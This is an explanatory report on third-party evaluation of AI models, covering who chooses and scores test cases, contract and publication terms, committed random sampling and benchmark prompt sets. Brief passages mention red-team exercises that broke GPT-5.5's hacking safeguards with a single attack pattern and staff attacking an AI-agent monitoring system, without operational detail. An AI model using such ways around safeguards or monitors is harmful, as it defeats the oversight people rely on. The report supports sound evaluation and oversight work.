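# Separating who selects the test cases from who scores them in third-party AI evaluations

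## Who chooses, who sees and who scores: the parts of a third-party evaluation

A third-party evaluation of an AI model is a test that an organisation other than the model's developer runs or scores. Customers, insurers and governments rely on such tests because they can seldom examine a model themselves and would otherwise have only the figures of the developer, which has a stake in the result. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (Stanford HAI, 2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, who told a workshop that, as standard practice, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Writing the test and grading it are separate jobs, and an outside body can take over one while the developer keeps the other. The published report may look much the same whichever job the outside body did.

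### The four parties

The *developer* is the organisation whose model is under test. The *evaluator* is the outside organisation that runs the evaluation or scores its results. The commissioning body asks for the work and usually has a large say in the question and the budget. It is often the developer. A *commissioned evaluation* is a third-party evaluation that the developer requests, and usually pays for or supports with access and credits. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that outside evaluators typically get access when a frontier company (one that builds the most capable general-purpose models) opts in or pays, and that the company controls the terms either way. Legislatures have also begun to require such work. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 under which large frontier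 developers must undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

The fourth party is the reader, meaning anyone who acts on the published result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers. Few of these readers see the prompts or the model's answers. Many don't get a proper account of the method either, because system cards (the documents developers publish alongside a model) often leave out the details of outside testing.

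Evaluators can have a stake in the results too. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Drawing on earlier research, they warn that people who depend on a company's systems feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead to them losing access, even when nobody censors them.

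### Cases, selection and scoring

A *case* is one unit that receives a score: a prompt and its response, an attempt at a task, or a logged conversation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item" for the question alone in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and notes that others say "sample" or "example". The difference matters when an evaluator runs the same prompt several times, because one item then yields several cases. A model that gives a dangerous answer on one attempt in five fails that prompt if the worst attempt counts and passes if the majority counts.

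*Selection* means deciding which cases to score, and the *sampling frame* is the full list they come from. *Scoring* means judging each selected case against a stated standard, and the *rubric* is that standard in writing. The Network defines a rubric as having discrete levels, each with explicit criteria, which the evaluator works out with subject experts. The scorer can be a person or another language model. If it is a model, the Network tells evaluators to check its scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

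### A bank of 1,000 prompts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model gives a harmful answer, and has a bank of 1,000 prompts. The model fails on 2% of the 800 easy prompts (16 failures) and 32% of the 200 hard ones (64 failures). That is 80 failures in 1,000, so the true failure rate on this bank is 8%.

If the developer chooses 200 prompts, all from the easy group, the evaluator should find about four failures and report 2%. Careful scoring won't change that result, even if a second scorer checks every judgement. A fair random draw of 200 from the whole bank would contain about 16 failures, and would contain four or fewer less than once in 3,000 draws, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the low figure. But only someone who knows what was in the bank can make that calculation.

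Bias can also enter a step earlier, in the sampling frame. If the list the developer provides omits the 200 hard prompts, a random draw from it also gives 2%, and the evaluator can truthfully call the sample random.

In the reverse case, the evaluator draws 200 prompts at random from the full bank, but the scoring is lenient. About 160 of the prompts are easy and 40 are hard, and the model fails on about 16. The rubric might excuse any harmful answer that comes with a warning, so that three in four failures go uncounted. The scorer then records four failures, and the reported failure rate is again 2%. With both faults together, the scorer records one failure in 200, or 0.5%.

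Neither separation can replace the other. A scorer sees only the cases that arrive and has no way to learn about the hard prompts that didn't. A random draw makes the sample resemble the bank, but it doesn't affect whether the answers are scored correctly. If the scoring is wrong, a bigger sample only estimates the wrong number more precisely. A second team that rescores the 200 easy prompts will confirm the 2%, and so will the same lenient scorer given a fresh random sample. An investigator needs the sampling frame and the rule for the draw to find the fault in selection, and needs another scorer to apply a sound standard to the answers to find the fault in scoring.

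A lopsided sample is sometimes the right one. An evaluator who tested only the 200 hard prompts would report 32%, which is a good measure of how the model handles hard requests but a bad estimate of the overall rate. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes assessors who mainly rerun results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of limited time as long as nobody reads the outcome as an average.

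### Where a developer can influence the result

The two most obvious ways for a developer to skew a result are to choose the test cases and to score them. There are at least five others, several of which involve neither selection nor scoring. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to the same bank of prompts.

| Point of influence | What kind it is | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
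| Defining the question | Neither, though it shapes the frame and the rubric | If half of real requests are hard, the rate that matters is 17%, and the bank's 8% answers the wrong question |
| Supplying or choosing cases | Selection | Easy prompts only: 2% |
| Seeing cases before or during the run | Neither | A model that has trained on the chosen prompts fails few of them and does no better on the rest |
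| Choosing the model version | Neither | The 8% may describe a version that customers never use |
| Scoring | Scoring | Three failures in four excused: 2% |
| Contesting scores | Scoring, or selection if the case drops out | Four of 16 failures overturned: 6% |
| Approving publication | Neither | The reader never learns of the 8% |

The first choice in an evaluation is what question it should answer, and that choice can determine most of the later ones. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own testing from those in which the assessor applies its own methods. Confirmation can mean rerunning the developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring. A third party does carry out this rerun, and it can expose a coding error or a misreported number, but the developer has already chosen the test cases and the scoring standard. The rerun would not reveal that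 the test set was too easy unless the assessor also reviewed how the developer designed the test, which the Forum treats as a different exercise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating approaches the company has already chosen.

Writing the test cases does not give a group control over the rest of the evaluation either. Adan and colleagues distinguish *content authority*, the power to contribute tasks or data, from *framework authority*, the power to decide what counts as harm, which metrics and automated scorers to use and how to analyse the results. In their example, a 2025 joint exercise by government AI institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing and analysis, and Adan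 and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. No developer was distorting the evaluation in this case, but it shows that readers can learn little about who decided what from the phrase "took part in the evaluation".

It is hard to keep a developer from seeing the test cases. OpenMined points out in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that an evaluator who sends prompts to a company, for instance through its online interface, risks disclosing the test to the company being tested. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds software to avoid this, so it has an interest in the problem, but the problem is real. If prompts or their answers get into training data, they cause *contamination*, which means that later scores partly measure what the model has already seen. A developer who first sees the prompts during a run can't teach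 them to a model whose weights are already fixed, but it could adjust the filters around that model before the run ends or train its next model on what it saw.

The version under test tends to get too little attention. The Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider and the settings, and warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Developers sometimes have a good reason to supply an unusual version. The Forum notes that one with limited safety training can help an assessor measure underlying capability. But readers can be misled if they apply the finding to another version. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version examined and have it reassessed after an update.

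Brundage and colleagues favour giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, provided that this does not become influence over the conclusions. Even honest corrections can bias the result, because a developer has every reason to dispute failures and none to dispute passes. Suppose the scorer records 16 failures in a fair sample of 200, but four of these are mistakes and the scorer has also missed four real failures. The errors cancel, so the recorded failure rate of 8% is correct. If the developer then successfully contests the four mistaken failures, the rate falls to 6%, and four valid corrections have made the estimate worse. If the parties instead agree to discard a disputed prompt as ambiguous, they have changed the selection after seeing the score.

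The contract usually determines who has the final say over publication, and that party can mislead readers without changing any scores. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies with employee-like privileges. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the independence of that work.

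The single label "independent" is too coarse to be much use for so many separate points. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 27-question form for documenting evaluations. The form covers, among other things, who made the evaluation, where its inputs come from, whether it has a hidden test set, and who or what judges the outputs. An evaluation can do well on one of these and badly on another.

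### Two pairs of terms that sound alike

*Selection after the fact* means drawing the cases only once the system's outputs are fixed, so that the developer cannot prepare for them. *Selective reporting* means choosing which results to publish after seeing the scores. Suppose the model has answered all 1,000 prompts and nobody can alter the answers. An evaluator who then draws 200 at random and publishes the result protects the estimate, because the choice is made without seeing the scores. But if the evaluator splits the 1,000 answers at random into five batches of 200 and scores them all, the developer can bias the estimate by publishing only the batch with the fewest failures. That batch will show a failure rate of about 6% on average, lower than the rate for all 1,000 answers, even though every batch was a fair sample and every score was correct. *Preregistration*, in which evaluators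 fix their objectives and methods before they collect any data, makes selective reporting easier to spot.

The other pair of terms shares the word "blind". In *blind scoring*, the people or models scoring an output do not know which system produced it, which guards against favouritism. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's recent pilots as *double-blind evaluations*, meaning that the developer cannot see the prompts and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In a drug trial, by contrast, "double-blind" usually means that neither the patients nor the researchers know who received the treatment. Scorers in a double-blind AI evaluation may still know which model wrote an answer, and blind scoring can be done on prompts that the developer wrote and trained on. NIST's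 *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a testing programme at the US standards institute, applies the word to data instead, offering tests on "blind data" in a sequestered environment to reduce the risk of contamination.

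## How a commissioned evaluation is set up

The contract for a commissioned evaluation largely determines who chooses the cases, who scores them and which scores anyone else sees. Readers rarely see its terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is a partial exception, because it explains how the company works with outside testers and prints excerpts from its agreements with them. OpenAI chose the excerpts, and they don't make up a full contract, but they are specific enough to follow an engagement from the request to the published report.

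### What the developer asks for

OpenAI commissions three kinds of work. In an *independent evaluation*, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about a capability. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, planning laboratory work, and offensive cybersecurity. Some of the tests were the evaluators' own. For example, the nonprofit METR used its time-horizon measurement, which estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete. OpenAI named the capability it wanted tested, but the evaluator selected the test cases and scored them.

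In a *methodology review*, outsiders assess how the developer did its own testing. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it into a serious biological or cyber threat. OpenAI did the retraining and ran every test case itself. It shared the method and results with reviewers over several weeks, changed the final procedure in response, and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. OpenAI said it kept the experiment in-house because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to run it, which is plausible.

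The last kind is *expert probing*. OpenAI invited outside specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, and to score how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. The specialists both wrote and scored the cases, but OpenAI set the question and used their answers in its own assessment.

The Frontier Model Forum classifies these evaluations by purpose. *Confirmation* means checking a developer's own tests, and *robustness* means testing by other methods. *Supplementation* means bringing in expertise or staff that the developer lacks, usually to build tests for its internal use. Only robustness is defined in a way that leaves the method to the assessor. That assessor may still not be an outside party, because the Forum allows internal staff to do this work if they are sufficiently independent of the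 team that ran the original tests.

| Type of work | Who chooses the cases | Who scores them |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the developer's tests (confirmation) | Developer | Evaluator, by the developer's method |
| Reviewing methods or safety arguments (confirmation) | Developer | Developer, with the evaluator commenting |
| Independent evaluation (robustness) | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Expert probing | Outside experts | Outside experts, through a survey |
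| Building tests for internal use (supplementation) | Outside specialists, at the developer's request | Depends on the contract |

Real engagements can fit more than one of these rows. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 against misuse for hacking, OpenAI chose and provided the malicious requests, while the Institute chose the attack. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the Institute's experts found a single attack pattern that got prohibited answers across those requests, and built custom software to apply it.

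That division did little harm in this case because the attack worked, and OpenAI had no motive to supply requests that would make its own safeguards fail. If the attack had failed, readers would have needed to know whether OpenAI had included the requests that its safeguards handle worst. A developer's choice of cases therefore weakens a reassuring result much more than an alarming one.

### Payment and the size of the test

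OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors money, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. No payment depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to score leniently. But an evaluator may still score leniently to protect its access and, as Brundage and colleagues point out, its chances of future work.

Credits also limit how much testing an evaluator can do. An evaluator that wants five attempts at each of 1,000 prompts needs 5,000 runs. If it can only fund 1,000, it has to cut prompts or attempts. For agents that work through long tasks, the budget can also change how capable the model appears. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.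 A developer could therefore make a dangerous capability look smaller by limiting credits, without changing any test cases or scores.

### Scope and access

The commission determines what the evaluator examines, and a narrow scope can hide a problem just as an easy test set can. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that a company's flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier internal model or customer version. They want auditors to be free to widen the scope in response to what they find during the work.

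By default, OpenAI gives assessors the models it intends for the public, and it grants deeper access when an evaluation needs it. For some tests it has supplied early versions, versions without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and the final launch candidates. Testing the final candidates protects against findings that apply only to a version nobody will use. OpenAI also agrees "where needed" not to retain data from the tests, which affects whether an evaluator can reuse its prompts.

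Developers can give evaluators advice on method along with access to a model. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a version it calls "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex. A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its tools and keeps track of its progress. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to preserve the important context.

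A developer's advice on how to run an evaluation isn't necessarily self-serving. Advice that raises the score would help the developer's business on a public ranking of coding ability, but it works against the developer's interest in a reassuring result when the test is for dangerous capabilities. In either case, the evaluator can run the recommended setup alongside its own and report both results.

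An evaluator can control the entire test design and still need the developer's permission to run it. Adan and colleagues separate *design authority*, which covers the tasks, metrics, priorities and authorship of findings, from *infrastructure authority*, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation depends on. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects they examined, teams that had design authority but lacked full control of the infrastructure reached partial independence at most. The two projects that reached high independence, one on Ugandan speech recognition and one on South African sentiment analysis, had both kinds of authority. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues concede that the pattern follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

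METR can bring its own tasks to an evaluation of an unreleased model, but the developer must supply the model and can decline to supply the next one. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Such a refusal would then count against the company in the published conclusion.

### Who owns the results and who may publish them

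In its excerpts, OpenAI calls the evaluator's results "Supplier Work Product". Under one clause, the evaluator either keeps the right to use these results for research or receives that right back from OpenAI under licence, which implies that OpenAI owns the results in some agreements. The use must be non-commercial and must not disclose confidential information, and OpenAI must give written approval before publication.

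Another clause makes all of this work product confidential and lets the supplier use confidential information only for its services to OpenAI. The excerpts omit the definitions that determine whether this covers test prompts. If it does, an evaluator who writes 1,000 prompts for OpenAI would need permission to run them on a competitor's model. An evaluator who brings an existing test set is in a stronger position, because the clause exempts information that the supplier can show it already rightfully held.

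OpenAI also treats the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential. A version counts as non-public if the company has not released it by the planned date of publication. Outputs from an early version, or from one without safeguards, therefore stay confidential if that version is never released, even after the model goes on sale. These outputs are often the best evidence of what the model can do without its filters. One of the excerpts ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding would be mostly of historical interest.

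OpenAI says that its practice is to review publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the contract clause it has published requires the company's written approval without limiting the grounds for refusal, so an evaluator who disagreed with a refusal would find little in that clause to rely on. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, which could stop an evaluator from telling readers how it and the developer divided the work.

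Evaluators can disclose some of this if the developer allows it. METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation opens with a note that METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Readers can at least see that OpenAI had the power to block it.

A veto doesn't always lead to a flattering report. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to review its argument that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low. METR's published review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy and published an appendix on the review process. It also promised to update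 the review if Anthropic's public version changed in ways that affected METR's opinion. Both reviews count as confirmation because METR was judging Anthropic's evidence and reasoning. They show that an outsider with privileged access can criticise a developer in public, but not how often an evaluator has agreed to soften a finding.

A developer with the right to approve publication can also report selectively across evaluators. It could give the same bank of prompts to five evaluators and approve only the most favourable report, which would have the same effect as publishing the best of five batches. No evaluator would have done anything wrong, and none could detect the problem without knowing about the other four. A public register that listed each commissioned evaluation before its results were known would show that reports were missing.

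### What the standards require

Negotiating these terms one contract at a time favours the developer, which can take its business to a more accommodating evaluator. AEF-1, a standard that Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, is meant to set minimum terms. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and should ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power for exploratory testing, enough time to be thorough, and autonomy over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The standard also covers transparency about methods. Brundage and colleagues add that it prohibits payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

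OpenAI's published terms meet the requirement on payment but look weaker on autonomy over how results are presented, because of the approval clause. A developer can correct errors and protect secrets without a general veto. For instance, it could have a fixed period to object to specific passages on listed grounds.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

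| Level | Duration and access | What it means for the choice of cases | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off | The auditor runs private test suites but takes the company's statements largely on trust | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | The auditor also reruns a sample of the company's internal tests, and can catch cherry-picked results | $1 million or more |
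| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models | The auditor may examine any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; adds hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Several independently selected teams look for deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that only the first was achievable immediately and that the upper two would need substantial research.

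Neither framework explicitly requires the evaluator to choose the cases, though both come close by giving it control over methods. An evaluator with that control can write or draw its own cases, but it can also accept the developer's. At AAL-2, for example, the auditor reproduces a sample of internal tests, but the description doesn't specify who draws the sample. If the company chooses the tests, the exercise can't do much to catch cherry-picking. Adding a sentence that requires the auditor to draw the sample from a complete list of the tests the company ran would fix this. Ensuring that the list is complete is the hard part, and it is one reason why the higher levels include access to logs and records of computing use.

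The people behind these proposals also have interests. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models helped write the Assurance Levels, and would gain work and influence if audits became standard. This is a reason to involve customers and regulators in setting the final rules, but not to dismiss the proposals, most of which borrow from auditing in older industries.

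### Can an evaluator afford to be critical?

The most common objection to commissioned evaluation is that the evaluator depends on the developer more than the reverse. Other fields have tried to limit this dependence by monitoring the share of an audit firm's income that comes from one client, often with a threshold of 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt those thresholds would work for frontier AI, because there are too few companies. An evaluator with four equal clients would get 25% of its income from each, which exceeds both thresholds.

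Some evaluators also sell test materials to developers. A specialist firm might build a private set of biology questions for a company's internal use, then evaluate the same company's next model. The firm would have a financial reason to please the company, and the company might already own questions very similar to those in the evaluation. A similar concern arose when OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, on which its own models were then scored. Brundage and colleagues would keep auditing strictly separate from other services such as consulting, and would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit.

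One response is to refuse payment. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although it does take access and tokens from the companies. It can do this because it raises money elsewhere, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Few evaluators could raise that much, so refusing payment can protect only a handful of organisations rather than a whole industry. METR also still depends on the developers for access and tokens, which are part of what Adan and colleagues call infrastructure.

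Developers could instead pay into a shared fund. A proposal in Tech Policy Press calls for an AI Assessment Fund financed by the frontier companies, so that developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its members to provide the first money. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, and if it controlled the grants, an evaluator who offended one member might worry about how the others would react. The fund would need trustees separate from the Forum to decide which evaluator gets which job. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues require that the money come from somewhere other than the audited company.

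Public evaluators such as NIST and the UK AI Security Institute have their own budgets, so they don't face the pressure that comes from depending on fees. But developers still control access to unreleased models, and a government body may still need an invitation to test them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had "granted" the US and UK institutes early access to o3, and the later GPT-5.5 safeguard test relied on OpenAI's list of requests.

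### Laws and pledges

A legal duty to admit evaluators could change that, because a developer could no longer punish criticism by denying access. So far, the law addresses whether developers must admit an outside evaluator more than what the evaluator may choose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, requires an annual audit of each large frontier developer, but an auditor could satisfy it by confirming the company's own tests, unless the rules or the contract also give the auditor control over the test cases.

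Under voluntary commitments, even more depends on the contract. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to embed outside evaluators could give those evaluators more control over which cases they test, because someone with an employee's access can look through internal tests and logs and decide what to examine instead of waiting for the company to send a sample.

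There are small precedents for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. In March 2026, METR described how one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Embedded evaluators will need the same freedom to choose their targets, and the right to publish their findings without the host's approval.

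## Choosing the cases before the run

A contract can give an evaluator full control over the cases, but the evaluator still has to get them from somewhere. It can write new ones, use a hidden test set that its owner withholds from developers and the public, buy cases from contractors, or accept them from the developer. The choice affects who knew the cases before the run and who could have left the awkward ones out. (Logs of real conversations are another source, but an evaluator can draw on them only once the outputs exist.)

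### Four sources of cases

No model can have trained on new cases, but results on old ones can be badly misleading. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of the ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but all of them were among the site's easiest, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

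New cases are also expensive. Expert writers may need hours for each one, and first drafts contain mistakes. The evaluator can't compare the result with last year's model unless it can still run that model on the new cases. Some evaluators save money by generating fresh variants from a template, although a developer who works out the template can train on it.

A hidden test set can be reused in many evaluations, which saves the work of writing new cases and lets readers compare scores across models. It works only while it stays hidden, and each run through a developer's online interface risks exposing it. Outsiders also can't check it for errors, which mattered a great deal for the FrontierMath benchmark.

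Contractors can supply specialists and large numbers of cases, but the firms that write good test prompts often also sell training data to developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) discusses Scale AI, which sells training data and runs SEAL, a set of model rankings based on private tests. A client's model might score well simply because the same people, with the same habits, wrote both its training data and the test.

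To estimate the effect, Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a small model on GPT-4o's answers to 10,000 instructions and another copy on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. They had both larger models judge the copies' responses to 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39% of the time. The larger models stood in for human annotators and judged answers instead of writing prompts, so the experiment is better evidence of bias in scoring than in selection. It still shows that a shared source can favour one model even when everyone acts in good faith.

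The developer is often the quickest source of cases and sometimes the best informed, because it sees how people try to misuse its products. An evaluator could reasonably accept the developer's list, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with malicious queries from OpenAI. Using that list lets the evaluator's experts spend their limited time attacking the safeguards. It also establishes in advance which requests the safeguards should block, so the developer can't later claim that a breach was an allowed answer.

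The result supports the claim that a skilled attacker can get prohibited answers to those requests. Readers can't use it to estimate what share of all malicious requests would succeed, because nobody sampled the list from a wider population. OpenAI itself recommends that evaluation reports state which claim a test supports and describe the tasks in enough detail to show what it measured. For a safeguard test, that description should include who wrote the requests. To support a broader claim, an evaluator can add requests of its own and report the two groups separately. A much higher breach rate on the evaluator's requests would suggest that the developer's list was too easy.

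### A draw that nobody can steer

Wherever the cases come from, an evaluator with more than it can run has to choose a sample. The bank of 1,000 prompts in the earlier example has 800 easy ones, 200 hard ones and a true failure rate of 8%. The evaluator could use the following procedure to draw 200 prompts in a way that a sceptical reader can trust.

1. Put all 1,000 prompts in one file, in a set order, and label each one easy or hard. This is the sampling frame.
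2. Add the rules to the file. The two groups, or *strata*, contribute in proportion to their size, so the sample will have 160 easy prompts and 40 hard ones. The rules also name the program that will make the draw and say what happens if a prompt turns out to be unusable.
3. Publish a commitment to the file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The evaluator should first add a long random password to the file, so that somebody who already has the prompts can't use the hash to confirm it.
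4. Agree on a *seed*, the number that starts the program's random-number generator. The evaluator and the developer each pick a long random number in secret and publish a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are public, both reveal their numbers, and the two combined are the seed.
5. Run the program. It shuffles each group and takes the first 160 easy prompts and the first 40 hard ones. If one is unusable, the next in line replaces it.

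The same file, program and seed always produce the same 200 prompts. The evaluator can keep the prompts secret and later let a trusted reviewer check the file against the published hash and repeat the draw.

The order of these steps is essential. Suppose the evaluator chooses the seed alone, after the list is final, and knows from an earlier run which 80 prompts the model fails. A fair draw contains about 16 of them, and contains four or fewer only about once in 50,000 tries. A computer can try 100,000 seeds in minutes, which gives the evaluator about an 86% chance of finding such a draw. The evaluator can then publish the list, the program and the seed. Anyone who repeats the draw will get the same 200 prompts and the same failure rate of 2%, even though the evaluator rigged the draw.

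Publishing a commitment to the seed doesn't prevent this if the same person chose both the seed and the list, because that person could have done the search before committing. Someone who already knows the seed can also rearrange the list until the seed selects the prompts they want. So different people must choose the seed and the list, each without knowing the other's choice.

Stratifying the sample also gives some protection. Without strata, a cheat who knew only the difficulty labels could search 100,000 seeds for a sample with about 20 hard prompts instead of 40, which would lower the expected failure rate to about 5%. If the sample must contain 40 hard prompts and 160 others, knowing the labels alone doesn't help the cheat.

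The two-number method assumes that at least one party is honest. Readers of a commissioned evaluation may doubt that, since the evaluator and the developer could agree on their numbers in private. A safer seed is a number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of a named public lottery on a date after the commitment. This also removes the risk that the party due to reveal its number second will refuse because it dislikes the resulting sample.

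Drawing equal numbers from each stratum is also sensible. An evaluator who draws 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones will find about two failures in the first group and 32 in the second. The raw rate is 17%, but weighting the groups by their share of the bank gives 8% again. The weighted estimate is also a little more precise than one from a proportional sample, usually within about 2.5 percentage points of the truth instead of three. But the weights have to be in the committed file, or somebody could look at the results and then decide whether to report 8% or 17%.

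All this takes only perhaps a day of work and leaves somewhat less freedom to tidy up the prompts later. But it can't bring back hard prompts that were left out of the file.

### AILuminate's three sets of prompts

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has had to handle selection on a much larger scale. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of MLCommons's safety benchmark, which tests whether chatbots give harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm.

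The *practice* set has 12,000 prompts that developers can use to find problems. A tenth of it is public and the rest is available on request. The *official* set has another 12,000, which MLCommons keeps confidential and uses for the published grades. MLCommons also holds back *reserve* prompts so it can rotate them into the official set over time.

MLCommons collected more than twice as many prompts as it needed for one test and drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool. A model that nobody has tuned to the practice prompts should therefore score about the same on both. If it fails 8% of the time, the two scores should differ by less than about 0.7 percentage points 19 times out of 20. If a model's practice score is better than its official score by much more than that, the model has probably been tuned to the practice prompts.

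This check has a gap because suppliers could write several variants of one original prompt, as long as the variants weren't essentially identical. If the random split treated each variant as a separate prompt, some original prompts will have variants in both sets. Training on the practice prompts would then improve the official score too, shrinking the difference between the practice and official scores. Assigning all variants of a prompt to the same set would avoid this problem. MLCommons has the information to do this because it required suppliers to hand over their templates.

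The reserve prompts guard against gradual leaks of the official set. MLCommons tested some systems through their developers' online interfaces, so those developers received the official prompts during the run. If a model later does worse on newly added reserve prompts than on old official ones, the old prompts have probably lost their value, and some published grades may already be too high. A recent pilot ran AILuminate prompts inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's operator can't read, to keep the developer from receiving them.

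MLCommons picked three suppliers from more than 25 candidates, and they wrote roughly equal shares of the prompts. Six MLCommons members scored the shortlisted proposals, and a seventh managed the process without scoring. The prompts had to be new and spread evenly across the categories and two kinds of user, one who asks for harmful material directly and one who knows a few simple ways to disguise the request. Suppliers also had to declare whether a language model had written or translated any part of a prompt.

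MLCommons owns the prompts, and its contracts forbid suppliers from licensing the same data to anyone else. That addresses the most direct conflict of interest, but a supplier's writers could still produce similar material for a developer, which is the subtler conflict that worries Bansal and Maini. Having three suppliers limits the influence of any one. MLCommons chose not to search the web for copies of its prompts, so a public leak could go unnoticed until scores began to drift.

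Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA contributed to the benchmark, and companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included in the first results. Developers' staff could therefore help define the hazards, even though the official prompts were confidential. MLCommons forbids studying the hazard categories and tuning a system to refuse those topics selectively, and it can permanently ban a developer who breaks its rules. The rule against selective tuning is hard to enforce because a system tuned that way may look much like a cautious one.

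### How much should be hidden?

AILuminate hides its official prompts but publishes the standard they test. Truong and colleagues argue that all benchmarks should separate the two in this way. They distinguish a benchmark's *content* (including the prompts, answer key and scoring rules) from its *design* (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does). They compare five existing tests on both content and design.

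| Test | Are the cases hidden? | How open is the design? |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, Stanford's language-model benchmark | No, apart from some medical items | Very open, with detailed documentation of scenarios and metrics |
| Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models | Partly, because users keep writing new prompts | Fairly open, with a public ranking method |
| NIST's face recognition test | Yes, often even after the test is over | Fairly open, with published protocols and detailed reports |
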